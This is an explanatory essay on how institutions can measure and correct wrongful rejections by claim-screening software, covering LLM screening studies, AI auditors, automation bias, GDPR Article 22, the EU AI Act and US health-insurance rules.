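The tool learns from the committee's verdicts, and its first version selected the CVs for which its predictions were least certain for the committee to judge. In simulations with 120 such verdicts, committees had to read 82% of the pile to find 95% of the suitable candidates, compared with 69% when the tool chose CVs at random, because most of the doubtful CVs were unsuitable ones that the committee would otherwise have skipped. With the extra reading, however, this version never left out a suitable candidate, while random selection left out 3% to 4% of them. An agency that concentrates its audit on doubtful claims faces a similar choice about how to use its reviewers' time.

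### Testing software before it screens anyone

An agency can estimate a new gate's recall before using it if people have already decided every claim in the test. Researchers who write systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, already record such decisions when they screen thousands of titles and abstracts. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) had language models screen 34,528 papers from 24 reviews. They counted the relevant papers that each model rejected, which they call lost evidence.

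They tested all 15 models on a sample of 1,726 papers. Four of the results show how little accuracy and precision reveal:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Relevant papers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 51% | 64% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84% | 69% | 41% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 60% | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 75% | 38% | 62% |

A manager who judged the models by accuracy or precision would choose Claude Opus 4.7, which lost 221 relevant papers. GPT-4o, an older model with the lowest precision of the four, lost 128. On average, the eight newer models lost 59% of the relevant papers and the seven older ones lost 49%. The newer models were more selective, so a larger share of the papers they kept was relevant.

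Accuracy was as uninformative here as in YouTube's figures, because rejecting every paper in the full set would have been 88% accurate, and the models tested on it averaged 87%.

AI may be able to do better than these results. Most of the newer models ran at a low reasoning setting, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The models were also given only titles and abstracts, which sometimes lacked facts that the criteria required, such as the year of publication. And designers can choose to favour recall. In an earlier study that Huotala and colleagues cite, two models together found 99% of the relevant papers, but only 27% of the papers they kept were relevant. That would still save a lot of reading if most papers were irrelevant.

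More worryingly, the average share of relevant papers that the models lost ranged from 18% in one review to 85% in another. Good results at one agency are therefore weak evidence of how the same software would do at another with different rules and claimants.

Strict rules can lose valid claims even when each judgement is fairly reliable. Huotala and colleagues had the newer models judge each criterion separately, then combined the answers with a fixed rule. This lost about ten more relevant papers per model than letting the model make the overall decision. One wrong answer can be enough to reject a paper. If a valid claim must pass six tests, and software judges each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the claim has a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of passing all six.

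The test material can also be too easy. Mohammadi and colleagues found that the language model they used to generate artificial CVs had written longer ones for stronger candidates. Every CV in the top group was longer than every CV in the other groups, so a program that only counted characters would have picked out the best 75 candidates perfectly. They made a new set in which all the CVs were about the same length, and their tool still did well, finding 95% of the suitable candidates after going through 48% of the pile. But counting mentions of the journals and conferences named in the job advert now worked almost perfectly. Before trusting a test, an agency should check whether a similarly crude rule can pass it.

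Testing a new gate on real past claims avoids the problem with artificial ones, but an agency needs an audit sample to cover the claims that the old gate rejected. The example agency could test a new gate on its 4,000 admitted claims and the 400 audited ones, weighted as before, and estimate how many of the 1,200 wrongly rejected claims the new gate would admit.

### A second AI as auditor

Software can reread every rejected claim for much less than adjudicators would cost. In the study of research papers, Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 4 cents per paper and GPT-4.1 mini about a sixth of a cent. At those prices, checking 6,000 abstracts would cost roughly $230 with Opus or $10 with GPT-4.1 mini. A thick claim file would cost many times more than an abstract, but probably still far less than an adjudicator's time. According to Magesh and colleagues, the US Social Security Administration already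 uses AI to flag possible errors in disability decisions.

An AI auditor is most useful for finding mistakes to correct. Suppose it rereads the 6,000 rejected claims and flags half of the 1,200 valid ones and a tenth of the 4,800 invalid ones. Adjudicators then read the 1,080 flagged claims and find that 600, or 56%, are valid, compared with 20% in a random sample. The agency can correct 600 wrongful rejections instead of 80.

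It still would not know about the other 600, which are among the 4,920 claims that the AI did not flag. If it assumed that the AI had found everything, it would put its error rate at 10% instead of 20%. Adjudicators therefore also need to read a random sample of unflagged claims. In a sample of 300, they should find about 37 valid ones, enough to show that the AI is missing many valid claims.

The AI may find fewer than the assumed half of the mistakes if it resembles the gate. Two models trained on similar text and given the same agency rulebook and faulty records may reject the same valid claims for the same reasons. If the auditor flagged only 120 of the 1,200, the gate would look 98% correct. Huotala and colleagues found that the models mostly agreed with one another, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, even though they missed about half of the relevant papers. They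 warn that high agreement could mean the models are reliable or that they make the same mistakes.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. Adding voters makes a majority vote more accurate only if each voter is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. Two models that disagree can't form a majority, so an agency could send a claim to an adjudicator if either model marks it as valid. This raises recall but gives adjudicators more claims to read. Using models from different companies may help a little, as would hiding the gate's score and reasons from the auditor.

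Some statisticians would try to estimate the total number of mistakes from the overlap between two ways of finding them. Suppose the AI finds 600 of 1,200 wrongful rejections and appeals reveal 180. If the two were independent, the AI would find about half of those 180, or 90, and the estimate would be correct at 600 × 180 ÷ 90 = 1,200. But obvious mistakes are easier for both the AI and the claimants to spot, which increases the overlap. If it were 150, the estimate would be only 720. Agarwal and colleagues reject this method for the same reason when comparing appeals with human audits.

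Human auditors, like appeal reviewers, can miss the same errors as the gate. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform's auditors usually work from the same rulebook and tools as the system they check, and a larger sample will only make a wrong figure look more precise. An agency could guard against this by sending some sampled claims to outside adjudicators, such as retired judges or claimants' lawyers, and asking them to apply the law instead of the agency's instructions.

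## Legal rights to human review and duties to measure errors

Few laws require an institution to check a random sample of the claims its software rejects. Most give each rejected person a right to ask for human review. Making appeals easier would help more of the people who appeal, but not those who never do. In the running example, an audit of 400 of the 6,000 rejections would show that roughly 1,200 of the 6,000 were wrong, but would correct only the 80 or so errors in the sample. Both audits and appeals are therefore needed to find mistakes and repair them.

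### When a score counts as a decision

The right to human review applies only if there has been a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

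The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice usually known as SCHUFA. A lender turned down a German woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA gave her a broad outline of its method but kept the details secret, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that when a lender relies this heavily on a score, producing the score is a decision under Article 22. Otherwise the credit agency would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked.

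The same reasoning could cover software that scores benefit claims for staff to confirm. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the ruling rests on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. The score looks like a decision if staff refuse 980 of every 1,000 low-scoring claims, but this is much less clear if they refuse 700, and the Court set no threshold. Ranked queues are even harder to classify because nobody refuses the claims at the bottom, yet if nearly all of those claims expire unread, the claimants are no better off than if staff had refused them.

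The Court read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so a regulator could act against an unlawful gate even if no claimant had complained. The Court also held that a law authorising automated decisions must require measures to minimise the risk of errors. This comes close to a duty to measure errors, since it is hard to minimise a risk that nobody has estimated. But the judgment doesn't specify how to estimate the risk or whether the estimate must include rejected claims.

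Article 22 may still change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would replace the prohibition with a looser rule. Member states appeared to drop that change in an early draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

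### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act puts duties on the companies that build "high-risk" systems and on the organisations that use them. The high-risk list in its Annex III includes software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. It also includes software that helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case.

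The coverage has gaps. For private health and life insurance, the list includes risk assessment and pricing but not claims handling. In courts, the Act's preamble excludes purely administrative tasks, so software that only sets the order in which judges see files may not be covered. A listed system can also be exempt from the duties if it only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people.

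Makers of high-risk systems must design them for an appropriate level of accuracy, state that level in the instructions, and monitor performance after sale. Users must assign competent people to oversee the software. Those people must be able to override it and be aware that people tend to trust it too much. Public bodies must assess the risks to fundamental rights before using a system. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation.

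None of these duties requires anyone to estimate wrongful rejections separately. The example gate makes 1,000 wrongful admissions and 1,200 wrongful rejections in 10,000 claims, so it is 78% accurate. A gate with 100 wrongful admissions and 2,100 wrongful rejections would also be 78% accurate. Monitoring after sale may not reveal the difference either, because users will mostly report results for admitted claims. A regulator could reasonably interpret "appropriate accuracy" as requiring an audit of rejections, but the text doesn't compel that reading.

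*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amendment adopted in July 2026 also delayed these duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems covered by product-safety law, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the benefits and justice systems discussed here.

### Error rates in American constitutional law

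American courts already have a test that asks about error rates. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether the government could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. The Court weighed three things:

- the importance of what the person stood to lose
- the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly take it away, and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk
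- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

It decided that a hearing afterwards was enough.

Applying the second factor requires an estimate of the risk of error. The parties in *Mathews* offered reversal rates ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of appealed decisions. Like the insurance figures, these rates don't show how many of all the decisions were wrong. The Court distrusted them, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. Reviewing a random sample of benefit terminations would have given a better estimate, but the Court did not ask for one.

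Engstrom and colleagues argue that due process may forbid some of the new bureaucratic methods in courts but require others. Systematic quality checks could plausibly be among those required. Due process binds only government, however. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that private insurers in Pennsylvania's workers' compensation system were not acting for the state when they withheld payment for disputed treatment. A privately insured patient therefore usually has to rely on a statute or contract.

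People who ask an agency to act against somebody else have a weaker position. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using certain drugs in lethal injections. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. It reasoned that agencies must choose how to spend limited resources, and that an agency that doesn't act isn't using its power to coerce anyone. A claimant can overcome the presumption if the statute sets guidelines for when the agency must act.

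*Heckler* doesn't stop people from challenging the refusal of a benefit that a statute entitles them to, but it would make suing a federal regulator hard if its software discarded valid complaints about employers or lenders. Lawsuits over child-protection reports face a similar obstacle. In 1989 the Court held that a Wisconsin county had not violated the Constitution when it failed to protect Joshua DeShaney from his father's violence, despite repeated reports. An agency's own measurements matter most in these settings because individuals can do so little to expose errors.

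### Rules on AI in American health insurance

The newest rules mostly concern who may deny coverage for treatment. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) found few federal standards written specifically for AI. Medicare Advantage insurers may not decide medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health professional must review each denial based on medical necessity. In Medicaid managed care, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make the decision to deny a service, but the regulations don't mention AI.

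The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) requires private employers' plans to give claims a "full and fair" review. The Department of Labor has not explained what that means when software reviews claims. ERISA also exempts plans that employers fund themselves from most state insurance law, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. State rules on AI therefore don't protect many people with employer coverage.

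Only nine states had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026, according to KFF's count as reported by Digital Health Insights. Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make denials based on medical necessity. California requires a qualified practitioner to review those decisions, and Arizona requires a provider to review a claim or request independently before the insurer denies it. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, list this year's additions. Georgia will require a licensed provider to review and approve denials from January 2027. Indiana forbids insurers to cut a payment by changing its billing code on AI's word alone, unless a professional has read the patient's record. Four other new laws combine limits on AI with some reporting or monitoring:

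| | Limit on AI | What the insurer must report or monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Decisions must rest on the patient's own history and circumstances | Annual certificate that it periodically monitors its AI for accuracy |
| Maryland | A 2025 law follows the Medicare Advantage rules | Quarterly number of denials, type of service, and whether software played a part |
| Utah | Professionals must use judgement independent of the AI | Whether it uses AI |
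| Washington | Only a licensed or qualified professional may deny | Number of prior-approval requests denied with AI's help, plus periodic performance reviews |

Maryland and Washington will learn how many denials involved AI, but not how many were wrong. Alabama's certificate and California's periodic accuracy checks come closer to measuring errors, but they would reveal little if insurers checked only whether the software agreed with their own staff.

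KFF notes that almost all the state laws with clinician rules cover decisions about medical necessity and don't necessarily apply to administrative refusals. Marketplace insurers rarely give medical necessity as the reason for refusing a bill, so most of their refusals may fall outside these laws.

Enforcement is patchy. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's automated system at any time, and Maryland's can investigate a sharp rise in denials. Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania have given regulators more direct access to information about denials, but large insurers can easily afford state fines, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results*. KFF describes one federal case in which the Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without judging each patient's medical need.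 The settlement created a fund to compensate people whose claims the administrator had improperly denied, including people who had never appealed. The case may not have involved AI.

Patients suing under ERISA have less to gain. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) calls the law's remedies notoriously limited. A patient who wins generally recovers the benefit, but not compensation for the harm of going without it. If an insurer wrongly refuses a $10,000 treatment and one in ten patients eventually forces it to pay, each refusal costs it $1,000 on average, plus legal fees. States can't easily add a larger penalty, because ERISA overrides much of state law. The Trump administration also wants Congress to override many state AI laws, though it would keep some general consumer protections.

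### Software that may approve but not refuse

Many of these laws in effect let software approve a request but require a clinician to make any refusal. There is a good case for this rule. Insurers approve most requests, so software can save time without refusing anyone. Its wrongful approvals cost the insurer money but don't deprive patients of care, and the insurer has a strong reason to look for them.

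Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,000 are valid. Its software immediately approves 8,000 of the valid ones and sends the other 2,000 requests, half of them valid, to clinicians. Reviewing these at ten minutes each takes about 333 hours. At the 1.2 seconds per claim that ProPublica reported for Cigna, it takes 40 minutes. Both reviews satisfy a law that requires only a clinician's decision. Utah also requires independent judgement, but a regulator could enforce that only by checking how reviewers work.

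The clinicians may also start to assume that a request is weak because the software did not approve it. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, worry that an AI summary can give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that clinicians judge harder cases without an AI-selected summary or a recommendation to deny. They acknowledge that this would save less time.

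The approve-only rule doesn't prevent delay either. If an insurer employs too few clinicians, the 1,000 valid requests in their queue can wait for weeks while the others go through in seconds. Washington forbids insurers to rely solely on AI to delay care, but a backlog due to understaffing isn't clearly caused by AI. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, the government says that clinicians make the decisions not to pay. Yet *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients have called the pilot "horrendous" and full of red tape. Those complaints don't show how common delays are, and the count of denials leaves out patients who give up waiting.

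### Whether human reviewers catch the software's mistakes

All these rights depend on a human noticing when the software is wrong, and the evidence that people do is mixed. Hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores, but in the mid-Atlantic bail study, most judges who overrode the software did worse than the software would have.

Experiments show that a wrong suggestion can badly mislead even experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that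 people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI.

Neither study tested insurance reviewers or caseworkers, who may have more time and better records, or much less of both. An institution can test its own reviewers by taking claims that independent adjudicators have judged valid and mixing them into the files marked for refusal. Suppose reviewers approve 30 of 100 such claims. If that rate holds for the 1,200 valid claims that the example gate rejects, a rule requiring human sign-off would lead to 360 being approved and leave 840 wrongly refused, though the agency could truthfully say that a human had made every refusal.

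Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He proposed that agencies be required to measure whether their form of oversight works, and to show evidence that it does, before they rely on it.

### Rights to evidence and rewards for audits

Other proposals would make individual rights more useful. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that an explanation is of little use to someone who can't test it. A person who learns that their risk score was 0.73 still doesn't know whether the software used the right data. Stewart proposes a right to submit altered facts to the system and see whether the result changes, without seeing the code. A Brazilian applicant for maternity pay could have changed her answer about leave from "no" to "yes"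 and seen at once why the software had refused her. If she had told a journalist or a lawyer, her test could have helped thousands of others.

The EU may be moving in this direction. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of how software actually used their data. The court suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

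Stewart's evidence comes from 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 in which they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 in which they obtained none. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases get as far as obtaining evidence, because strong cases attract good lawyers, who are better at obtaining it. Another limitation is that one researcher coded all the cases. In six disputes with online platforms, the challengers had full evidence and still lost because American law shields platforms from liability.

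AI could make refusals easier to understand and contest. Mello and colleagues suggest that insurers use it to write clearer denial letters, and that doctors use it to find the denials most likely to be overturned on appeal. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) encourages patients to use it too. But a tool that predicts success from past appeals could discourage people from appealing claims that an insurer has always wrongly rejected, which would make the insurer's worst errors even harder to detect.

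*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that government agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. This would give agencies a stronger incentive to look for errors, but the effect would depend heavily on the standards. If an agency could pass by auditing only admitted claims, it could receive deference without learning anything about wrongful rejections.

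### The case against heavier duties

The most obvious objection to a duty to measure errors is cost. At about $300 per review, auditing 400 claims costs $120,000. That is $20 for each of the example agency's 6,000 rejections, which a small agency might struggle to afford, but 2 cents per rejection for an insurer with six million. Small agencies could share reviewers or spread one audit over several years. Full human review of all 6,000 rejected claims would cost $1.8 million, so cost is a reason to prefer a duty to measure over universal review.

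Procedures also accumulate, and Caputo calls the resulting delay, cost and defensive paperwork a "scrutability tax". Caputo's example is an air-pollution standard that took three years and 700,000 public comments to revise. Delay is a serious objection to compulsory human review, because claimants wait while reviewers read. An audit can take place after the decision, when it no longer delays the claim, though it does take adjudicators away from pending claims.

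The privacy objection is harder to answer. In an audit, another stranger reads the medical or family records of someone who didn't ask for a review, and the agency must keep those records for longer. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the data they need and keep it no longer than necessary. A small random sample, strict confidentiality and prompt deletion would limit the intrusion. But a full review of a child-protection report could mean visiting a family that the county had decided to leave alone. Linking rejected reports to hospital records, as in the Colorado trial, is less intrusive but also less complete.

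A duty to count wrongful rejections could also push staff to approve too many claims. Suppose an agency responds to a bad audit by admitting 1,000 more doubtful claims, of which 300 are valid. Whether those 300 justify 700 wasted hearings depends on the stakes, and any investigation or payment that follows also burdens other people. In SNAP, a penalty for mistaken payments can encourage refusals, and a penalty for mistaken refusals would probably distort decisions the other way. Legislators could avoid this by requiring agencies to measure both errors with equal care and attaching no automatic penalty to either.

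An institution might also resist an audit because the results could be used against it. An insurer that discovers that 20% of its denials were wrong has produced strong evidence for future plaintiffs, while a competitor that never looked has nothing to disclose. A voluntary system therefore puts the institutions that check at a disadvantage. A law requiring every institution to conduct the audit would remove that disadvantage, and it could also limit penalties for institutions that promptly reopen the claims they find they decided wrongly.
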